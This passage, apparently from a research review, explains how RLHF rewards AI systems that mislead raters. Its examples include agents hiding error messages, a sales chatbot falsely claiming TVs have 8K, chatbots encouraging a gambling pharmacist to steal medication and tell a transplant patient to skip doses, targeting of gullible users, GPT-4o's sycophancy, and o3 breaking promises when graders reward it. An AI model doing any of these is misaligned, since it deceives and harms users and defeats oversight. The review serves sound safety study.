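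Similar controls have spread quickly. Threads introduced one in February 2026 and another in June, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026), which adds that the controls are also a way for companies to increase engagement. In October, Facebook began letting users add or remove interests through a chatbot (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). The effect of these controls will depend on how many people use them. Xu and colleagues note that only a limited share of users give explicit feedback, and those who rarely do will mostly get the ordinary ranking.

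## RLHF with raters who see only part of what the AI did

The newer recommenders ask people what they want, which helps only if people can tell whether they got it. RLHF depends on the same ability. Most people can judge a film once they have watched it, but someone who asks an AI agent to set up a computer may see only a short log of what the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF rewards when raters have to guess what they didn't see.

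### What comparisons reveal when raters see everything

The standard preference model in RLHF applies the Boltzmann rule to whole runs. A run $\vec{s}$ is everything that happens from start to finish, and its return $G(\vec{s})$ is the total reward the rater attaches to it. The probability that a rater prefers one run to another is

$$P(\vec{s} \succ \vec{s}\,') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G(\vec{s})-G(\vec{s}\,'))}}$$

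We can infer how much more raters value one run than another from how often they prefer it. With enough comparisons, we can infer the return of every run, apart from a constant added to all of them. That constant doesn't affect which policy is best, so with unlimited comparisons RLHF would recover the best policy. A wrong $\beta$ wouldn't change that, since it only scales all the differences by the same factor. Raters' errors help because the choices of a rater who never erred would show which run is better but not by how much.

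All of this assumes that raters respond to $G(\vec{s})$, the value of what actually happened. They can do that only if they know everything about the run that matters to them.

### Training on how good a run looks

Lang and colleagues keep the Boltzmann rule but change what raters apply it to. A rater sees an observation $O(\vec{s})$, such as a log, and forms a belief $B$ about which runs could have produced it. The rater then compares the returns they expect, given that belief. Standard RLHF still interprets the answers as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, and if each run always produces the same observation, it infers

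$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B\big(\vec{s}\,' \mid O(\vec{s})\big)\, G(\vec{s}\,')$$

$G_{\text{obs}}$ is how good the run looks to the rater. Training then maximises the policy's average $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of its average true return $J$.

In their main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA is worth another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA is worth −5. The agent can also use an installation command that suppresses error messages. The user dislikes hidden failures, so a failure whose error message is suppressed is worth $r$ less.

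The rater sees only the log. If it reports the drivers and says nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Let $p_H$ be the probability the rater gives to the hidden failure. The rater then values the silent log at

$$p_H(-4-r) + (1-p_H)\cdot 1 = 1 - p_H(5+r)$$

A failure that appears in the log is worth $1 - 5 = -4$. Hiding it therefore looks better whenever

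$$p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, the value Lang and colleagues use in their main experiments, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. A rater who is 70% sure that a silent log hides a failure therefore still rewards hiding. The innocent explanation, that the agent stopped in time, is worth 5 more than a visible failure, while a hidden failure is worth only 1 less, so even a modest chance of the innocent explanation makes silence look better than an error message.

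The table shows what this does to training when CUDA installs successfully half the time and the rater considers the two explanations equally likely.

| Policy | True average return | Average return as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Attempt CUDA, log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt CUDA, suppress any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that suppresses errors. The agent changes which log the rater gets, not how the rater interprets logs. When Lang and colleagues trained policies on simulated raters with different values of $p_H$ and $r$, the policies switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the values the formula predicts.

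### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Each is zero when the other is positive:

$$E^+(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})), \qquad E^-(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\, G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}))$$

$\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ are a policy's average overestimation and underestimation errors. Lang and colleagues say a policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the raters. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower but it is actually worse. Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets a supervisor for an hour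 a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Explaining the work for the full hour would leave the supervisor better informed but waste most of the meeting.

Their main theorem concerns a policy $\pi$ that looks best without being best, and a truly best policy $\pi^*$ that doesn't look best. If each run always produces the same observation, $\pi$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$. The proof is short. For any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals $J_{\text{obs}} - J$. Applying this to both policies and subtracting gives

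$$\big[\bar{E}^+(\pi)-\bar{E}^+(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\bar{E}^-(\pi^*)-\bar{E}^-(\pi)\big] = \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\big]$$

The right-hand side is positive because $\pi$ looks better but is worse. At least one bracket on the left must therefore be positive, so $\pi$ increases overestimation, reduces underestimation, or both. In the table, suppressing errors looks better by 1 and is worse by 0.5, and the total of 1.5 comes entirely from overestimation.

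Making raters more suspicious doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time, so that the agent should stop after the drivers, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. Attempting the installation and logging any error is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, which makes it the best-looking option. RLHF therefore selects an attempt that will probably fail, because a rater who sees an error knows that the agent isn't hiding it. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy, because the agent learns to hide failures if raters are too trusting and to make attempts that aren't worthwhile if they are too suspicious.

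The theorem does not establish how large the errors are, and it assumes the rater's beliefs stay fixed throughout training. Real raters who discovered a hidden error would presumably become more suspicious. Lang and colleagues also accept that people are not Boltzmann-rational, but they consider Boltzmann rationality an optimistic assumption and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

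### A rater who knows the policy

The gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ disappears if the rater knows exactly which policy the AI follows, knows how the environment works, and updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose the rater knows that the AI always attempts CUDA and suppresses errors. The rater can then be certain that a silent log hides a failure, and values it at −5. With even odds of success, the rater's average estimate of the return is $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-5) = 3$, which equals the policy's true average return.

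This holds for any policy, because a Bayesian rater's overestimates and underestimates of individual runs cancel out on average. Such a rater could give correct feedback on a policy by calculating the policy's expected return, without observing anything. But the same log must then get different ratings under different policies. A silent log is worth 1 from an agent that always stops after the drivers and −5 from one that always hides failures. Training changes the policy continually, so the rater would have to know about each change, and a reward model fitted to ratings of earlier policies would be out of date. Lang and colleagues describe this case as unrealistic and use it only to show where the problem comes from.

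### Modelling what raters believe

Designers could instead leave the raters as they are and correct the learning system's model of them, by specifying what the raters see and what they infer from it. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the true return completely.

In the second example, an agent installs Python, worth 1, and can then try to install NumPy, an add-on worth another 5. A failed attempt at NumPy loses 1. By default the log records only errors, so a log that doesn't mention NumPy means either that it installed successfully or that the agent never tried. The agent can also produce a detailed log that proves success, but the user finds this annoying. The best policy is to attempt the default installation, but standard RLHF never selects it. If raters tend to believe that a log without NumPy means success, stopping after Python looks better to them than the default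 attempt, because it always produces that log. If they don't, installing with the detailed log looks better.

Now suppose the system knows that raters who see a silent log think there is only a 10% chance that it was a quiet success. They rate the silent log at 1.5, and their ratings of unambiguous logs show that stopping after Python is worth 1. The system can solve $0.1x + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.5$ and correctly infer that a quiet success is worth $x = 6$.

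The same method fails for CUDA. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings can show designers only the average value of the two kinds of success. If raters consider them equally likely, a reward function that adds 10 to success with errors suppressed and subtracts 10 from ordinary success predicts the same ratings as the true one. A system that learned that reward function would suppress errors, even though its model of the raters was perfect. Designers could assume that both kinds of success are equally valuable, but the ratings provide no evidence for this.

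Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It is the set of changes to the return that some reward function could produce and that average to zero, under the raters' beliefs, for every possible observation. They tested the corrected method on four simulated cases in which standard RLHF missed the best policy. The corrected method found it in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck because the ambiguity remained there too. Small mistakes about the raters' beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return when there is no ambiguity. If ambiguity remains, some of the reward functions that fit the ratings lead to worse policies than ignoring the raters' limited view would.

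Few raters assign a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore models raters as judging features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security vulnerability. The true return is the total value of the features that are present, while a rating is the total value of those the rater believes are present.

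In one example, a rater judges four pieces of code and misses the only vulnerability among them. The ratings then contain no information about vulnerabilities, so a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits them as well as one that penalises vulnerabilities. Adding a fifth piece, in which the rater does notice a vulnerability, solves the problem. The difference between that rating and the rating of the code that seemed safe shows how much the rater dislikes vulnerabilities, and the system can apply this to the one the rater missed, even though the rater is still wrong about that code. This requires the system to have information about what the rater noticed in each case and to recognise vulnerabilities itself.

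Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a rater's beliefs exactly. They prove that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity. But broadening a model never reduces ambiguity and may increase it, so meeting the first requirement can make the second harder to meet. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

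Designers could also show raters more of what the AI did. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few expensive, fully informed ratings with many cheap ones, and letting raters question the AI about its actions. Questioning works only if training also makes the answers truthful, which is itself an unsolved problem. Another option is an assistance game, which can reward an AI for revealing an error that the person can then fix.

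### Models that learned to mislead their raters

Partial observability was an early problem in RLHF. In a 2017 experiment by Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI, which Lang and Forré describe, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The raters sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only between the camera and the ball, because from that angle it seemed to be holding the ball.

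Wen and colleagues found a similar effect in language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People who lacked the time or expertise to check the models' programs and answers to questions came to overestimate how well the models performed. These raters could in principle see the whole answer but couldn't evaluate all of it, so the theory still applies if the "observation" is the part of an answer that a rater manages to check. Denison and colleagues reported in the same year that a language model edited a file so that a simulated rater, who did not know about the edit, believed the model had completed a checklist.

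An AI can also mislead raters by what it tells them. Lang and colleagues' model leaves this out because its observations depend only on what has happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) studied it with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see the price and features of three products. The customer had one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask about features. A larger language model played the customer, chose what to buy and gave the ratings used for training. True utility was −1 for a purchase that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, with a maximum of 1.

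When the simulated customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended, training raised satisfaction while true utility fell below zero. In one case, the trained chatbot said that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Customers who believed it were satisfied until they owned the television. The same could happen with any chatbot trained on ratings that users give before they know the outcome.

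### Rating after the consequences

Liang and colleagues proposed collecting the rating later, in a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). The customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates the outcome, and the customer then rates the service. The simulated outcome can reveal, for example, that the television lacks 8K resolution, so a false claim that produces a sale no longer produces a good rating.

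The most important requirement for the simulation is that the chatbot's claims don't affect it. Designers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's input. The simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. If the simulator wrongly predicts that every television will last ten years, the chatbot still gains nothing by making the same prediction. In terms of the earlier examples, RLHS gives the raters an observation that the AI can't distort, without changing how they reason.

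Liang and colleagues tested the result on 200 people. Half got answers from a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half from one trained on hindsight ratings. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B, a small model by current standards. Participants decided whether to buy, rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
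|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of purchases regretted | 64% | 23% |

The differences in the last three rows are large and highly significant. A company that looked only at immediate ratings, shown in the first row, would see no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Training only on shopping also affected other behaviour. On tests for fabricated information, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

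The study is less informative about training on human feedback, because a language model supplied all the feedback used in training. The consequences were also unusually simple, since one fact determined whether a purchase was a mistake and the customer learned it at once. Advice about a career or an illness has consequences that take years to appear and are hard to simulate, and a chatbot would still have a reason to mislead people about anything the simulation left out. In the human study, participants who didn't buy anything received no new information before their second rating. If training worked that way, a chatbot could talk customers out of a good purchase without losing any reward.

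### What raters believe about the AI's abilities

Raters who see everything in a video may still disagree about what it is evidence of. A rater might judge a clip of a self-driving car by what happened in it, or by what that car would probably do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly. If raters prefer it and the trained car drives imperfectly, the car may drive off the cliff.

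They tested whether such beliefs affect ratings by showing some people a video before the task. One group watched a car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of a car driving legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. After attention checks and some random removals to balance the groups, 46 people remained in each.

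People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more often than people who had seen the good driver ($p = 0.015$). Dandekar and colleagues describe the effect as small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If you pick one person at random from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crashes gave the more cautious ratings is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that the other did. Neither group differed significantly from the people who watched no video. The evidence is fairly weak, since 113 of the 259 original participants failed the quality checks and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

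An ordinary reward model would represent this difference as greater concern for safety among people who had seen the crashes, when they may only have trusted the car less. In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the raters assumed it did. For three of the four agents, the raters whose assumption was correct produced the best policy. An agent that never moved at random scored 7.92 with raters who knew this, but 1.71 with raters who assumed it moved at random 30% of the time.

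They recommend telling raters about the AI's limitations, or regularly showing them its latest behaviour during training. The second suggestion has a possible drawback that they don't discuss. It lets the AI's behaviour affect its later rewards by changing what raters believe about its abilities. If training counted rewards across several rounds of rating, it could favour behaviour that makes the AI look more or less capable, depending on which earned better ratings.

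### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change people to fit a preference model, whereas researchers usually respond to a misspecified model by improving it. Participants compared short routes in a delivery game where each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the destination added 50. Under the standard preference model, people prefer the route that has collected more points so far. Under an alternative, the regret model, they prefer the route with better decisions, even if its benefits come later. The two models may therefore disagree about a route that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination, with only the standard model favoring it.

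The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of two groups that they tried to move towards one of these models. They used three methods:

| Method | People per group | Moved towards the standard model? | Moved towards the regret model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each route's score under the model | 39 to 43 | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | Yes ($p < 0.01$) |
| Teach people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes ($p < 0.01$) | Yes ($p < 0.01$) |
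| Change only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly ($p < 0.05$) | Not significantly |

Showing the scores is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward function that RLHF is supposed to discover. Teaching is more practical, but when people learned a model in one game and then rated routes in another, only the standard model carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. The control group's choices were also already close to the regret model, which left less room for change. The reworded questions, which replaced "Which path do you prefer?", were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?". In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to move people towards a third model moved them significantly towards the regret model instead.

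When people's choices conformed more closely to the assumed preference model, the inferred reward functions were usually better, and policies trained on them came close to the best possible score more often. The clear exception was the standard model. People who learned to follow it did so, but the reward functions inferred from their choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model, under which comparisons can leave the reward function underdetermined. Raters' choices can therefore fit the designers' assumptions better but reveal less about what the raters want.

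In this case the designers gain from influencing people, since their algorithm works better when people choose as it assumes. The aim is benign, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. But if designers let a system choose its own questions and scored it on how well it predicted the answers, the system would have the same incentive without that restriction. It could improve its score by making people more predictable, much as Krueger and colleagues' news recommender could by changing its readers' interests.

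The researchers could separate the two kinds of change because they had taught every participant the same scoring rules and could check the inferred reward function against those rules. Nobody has such rules for raters who judge medical advice or political arguments. If training changed what those raters valued, their ratings might fit the model just as well as if training had changed only how they answered.

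## Chatbots trained on the ratings of simulated users

Human raters are slow and expensive, so engineers sometimes train a chatbot on the ratings of a simulated user, a program that plays the part of a person. Liang and colleagues' television buyer was a simulated user. The most important assumption about how the simulated person behaves may be a single sentence in a prompt. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated users to study what a chatbot learns when its reward is the approval of the people it talks to.

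Companies have good reasons to train on users' approval, since thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cost nothing to collect and satisfied users come back. But a chatbot may have a lot of information about its user, so this training could teach it tricks tailored to that person. It usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so training on paid ratings can only teach it tricks that work on raters in general.

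### A user written in a prompt

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been safety-trained. In three of the four settings, the same model also played the user. For conversations about overspending, Williams and colleagues told it that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend" and asked how this user would rate the latest reply from 1 to 10.

In each round of training, the chatbot held a batch of conversations, the simulated user rated them, and the software labelled the best-rated sixteenth "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down". Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from single examples labelled good or bad instead of from compared pairs, then made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The updated chatbot held the next round's conversations.

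A third language model wrote about 128,000 openings for these conversations, in four settings.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk (12 topics, one reply) | Wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or steal, and rewards support | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking (4 kinds, two replies) | Can't see that the booking tool has failed, and tends to give low ratings for news of an error | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
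| Advice (8 topics, two replies) | Is unsure about doing something harmful, enjoys it if they do it, and may then rate the chatbot higher | Play down the risks, so that the user is more likely to do it |
| Politics (4 ideologies, one reply) | Asks a question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before this training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it began giving harmful replies, which became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and suggested how to keep anyone from noticing. In an advice conversation, a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that stops the body rejecting the organ, and the chatbot suggested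 taking a break from it. Harmful behaviour also increased significantly in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The four settings reward different behavior. In the advice setting, the chatbot gains by changing what the user does, because the user's experience affects the next rating. In the booking setting, it gains by giving the user a false belief, much like Lang and colleagues' agent that hides error messages. In therapy talk, it only has to please users as they already are. The conversation ends after one reply, so what happens to the gambler afterwards can't affect the reward. Williams and colleagues call all of this feedback gaming and distinguish it from tampering, in which an AI changes what people value.

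A short horizon does not remove the incentive to manipulate users here, because flattery earns high ratings immediately. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to 10 steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with short ones. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make long-horizon manipulation more effective.

### Two users in a hundred

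Few people who turn to a therapy chatbot want encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues split the simulated users in therapy conversations into two kinds. Susceptible users still rewarded support for harmful plans, while the others rewarded appropriate advice. The chatbot also received notes about each user, like those a commercial chatbot's memory feature provides. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

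Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans and to behave properly with everyone else. Williams and colleagues give the example of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife and wanted to stop. The chatbot offered to help him explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as willing to do so. When the notes described him as believing that the chatbot's advice was infallible, it responded to the same message by telling him to shout more often.

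Some made-up ratings show why training favours this. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 3, and other users do the reverse.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × 3 = 8.88 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 9 = 3.12 |
| Encouragement for susceptible users only | 9 |

Targeting is the best policy, but it raises average satisfaction by only 0.12, which a company tracking that average would see as a slight improvement. The training method can detect such a small gain because it labels individual conversations, so a single conversation with a susceptible user who gives a 9 can serve as a positive example.

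The notes in this experiment made it almost explicit which users were susceptible, so Williams and colleagues tried less obvious signs, in populations where half the users were susceptible. When the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the chatbot learned to target susceptible users even faster, perhaps because the word "gullible" had at first made the safety-trained model more careful. When the notes were removed and both kinds of user opened with identical messages, the chatbot had to work out which kind it faced from the user's next message. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

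These harder tests are weaker evidence about a small minority of susceptible users than they seem. With the ratings above, encouragement raises the chatbot's expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If half of users are susceptible, any evidence that points towards susceptibility is enough. If 2% are, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the evidence has to be more than 49 times as likely to come from a susceptible user as from anyone else. Detailed notes could provide such evidence, but a single message often could not. Removing the notes would therefore give rare susceptible users some protection, but the chatbot would no longer remember any user.

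### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that left the simulated users unchanged. The first was to mix published safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up three-quarters of the total. But it did improve the chatbot's scores on two standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language, where lower scores are better.

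| Chatbot | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback on users' work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot in the last row looks safer than the original model. The one in the third row looks about the same as the original because nothing in the tests resembles the users it targets.

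The second remedy was a filter in which another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data, whatever rating the user had given. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best everywhere. In therapy talk and politics, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

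In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming success but taught it to discourage people from booking. In one conversation, the booking tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass and had wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. The chatbot agreed that it could be and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. The filter often missed such replies, even though it was shown the failed tool call and told that hiding an error counts as deception. A stronger model might catch more of them. But the simulated user still disliked hearing about errors, so once lying no longer earned a thumbs up, the chatbot's best way to get one could be to make the booking seem like a bad idea.

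Reading the chatbot's reasoning might not help either. When Williams and colleagues had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, yet only one of 20 sampled replies advised against taking it.

### Were the users too easy to exploit?

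An obvious objection is that Williams and colleagues built the result into the experiment, since they told the simulated gambler to reward encouragement and the chatbot learned to encourage gambling. They concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and harmful acts that always turn out to be enjoyable.

Williams and colleagues reply that the result needs only a small minority of real users to give such ratings. Some people like to hear that they are right, some rate a reply before its consequences appear, and some can't see what the chatbot did. This reply is partly persuasive, because the last reason applies to nearly everyone, so the booking result does not depend on unusually vulnerable users. The prompts also didn't guarantee that a safety-trained model would start behaving harmfully within a few rounds, or that it would learn to treat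 2% of users differently. But the experiments can't show how often this happens with real people. Williams and colleagues agree that finding out would take experiments in real use, which they did not run, partly for ethical reasons.

More recent work has tested how closely simulated users resemble real people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) still described direct comparisons as scarce. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people work through 165 tasks with AI agents and compared them with 31 language models playing the user. The people gave nuanced judgements on eight aspects of quality, while the simulated users were uniformly more positive. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models did not reliably simulate people more faithfully.

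Adding the same amount to every rating would not change which conversations are rated highest, so generous ratings are not a problem in themselves. But if a simulated user gives high ratings to replies that would annoy a person, training will not discourage those replies. Ratings that are consistently high where people's ratings vary suggest that this happens.

Simulators also behave differently from real users during a conversation. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap. The simulators failed to reproduce some patterns in people's behaviour and showed others that people did not. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary strengths was a first step towards narrowing the gap.

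None of these studies examined users who reward harmful advice, so they don't show whether Williams and colleagues' gamblers are realistic. They are relevant, though, to the alternative of training on simulated users who all respond sensibly. That would remove the reward for encouraging a gambler, but the chatbot would get no practice with the people who most need careful answers, and the incentive would return as soon as the company trained on real users' ratings.

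### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It had trained the update using real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. It also reports that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but has no evidence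 that they do so broadly.

This fits the simulation results, but with real users instead of simulated ones. It is weaker evidence about the cause than the simulations are, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's account also does not cover whether the model singled out susceptible users.

Users' approval also helped to get the update released. The small group who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't test for sycophancy, and the company released the update anyway. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that picking the version people like best can reward flattery even if no training signal does.

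OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should discourage advice that people come to regret, but it also lengthens the period over which a chatbot could gain by changing what satisfies its users.

### What a model believes about its grader

A chatbot could also learn a more general strategy from such training: working out what its judge rewards and then doing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader, which in this study is an automated process that scores answers in training. Watching the model isn't enough to detect reward-seeking, because a model that serves its users and one that serves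 its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what users want.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers, according to which the grader favours one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership favours the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. Describing only one party's preference had not worked, because models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. If $R$ is the share of answers written in style $f$, the measure is

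$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{leadership wants } f)$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and in each case the other party wants the opposite style. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model tends to follow the grader.

They applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, models from later stages followed the grader more, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European Union law. The balance changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences.

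The same was true in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows the share of runs in which it broke the promise, and the last column shows the result of applying the formula above to those shares.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | $\Delta$ |
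|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The 9% figure shows how much its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that something in the documents favoured one party. When they tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the leadership or users, it usually identified the right party. But the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, which they attribute to incomplete training. The o3 models had no safety training,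 so the results don't describe the version OpenAI released.

If a chatbot learned to seek reward, designers would gain less from a better simulated user. A chatbot that had learned to care for its users' interests should keep doing so after training, but one that had learned to satisfy its judge would behave well only where it believed that a judge of that kind was scoring it. Højmark and colleagues warn that further training may only change such a chatbot's beliefs about what earns reward.

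Williams and colleagues' chatbots may not have learned a model of which users will approve. A chatbot that encourages people who like red could have such a model, or it could just have learned that encouragement goes with red. Changing its beliefs about what those users want, without changing the colour, could distinguish the two explanations, but Højmark and colleagues tested this only on coding and agentic tasks.

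## Assistance games and the decision to let a person switch the AI off

A chatbot trained on ratings gains from whatever raises the ratings, whether or not the person is better off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different objective, in which a person's behaviour is only evidence of what they want. In their model, now usually known as an assistance game, a person and an AI act in the same environment and receive the same reward:

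$$R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a_H$ and $a_R$ are the actions of the person and the AI, and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$, while the AI starts with a probability distribution over possible values of $\theta$ and updates it by watching the person. The AI's reward is what the result is actually worth to the person, so tricking them into approving of a bad result doesn't increase it.

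In standard RLHF, the AI learns first and optimises afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this order as a special case of the assistance game, in which the AI gets no more evidence once it is deployed. Its best option is then to maximise the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. It has no reason to ask a question or wait for a correction, because no answer will come in that model. In the full assistance game, the AI can learn while it acts, so it may do better by checking with the person before a high-stakes step.

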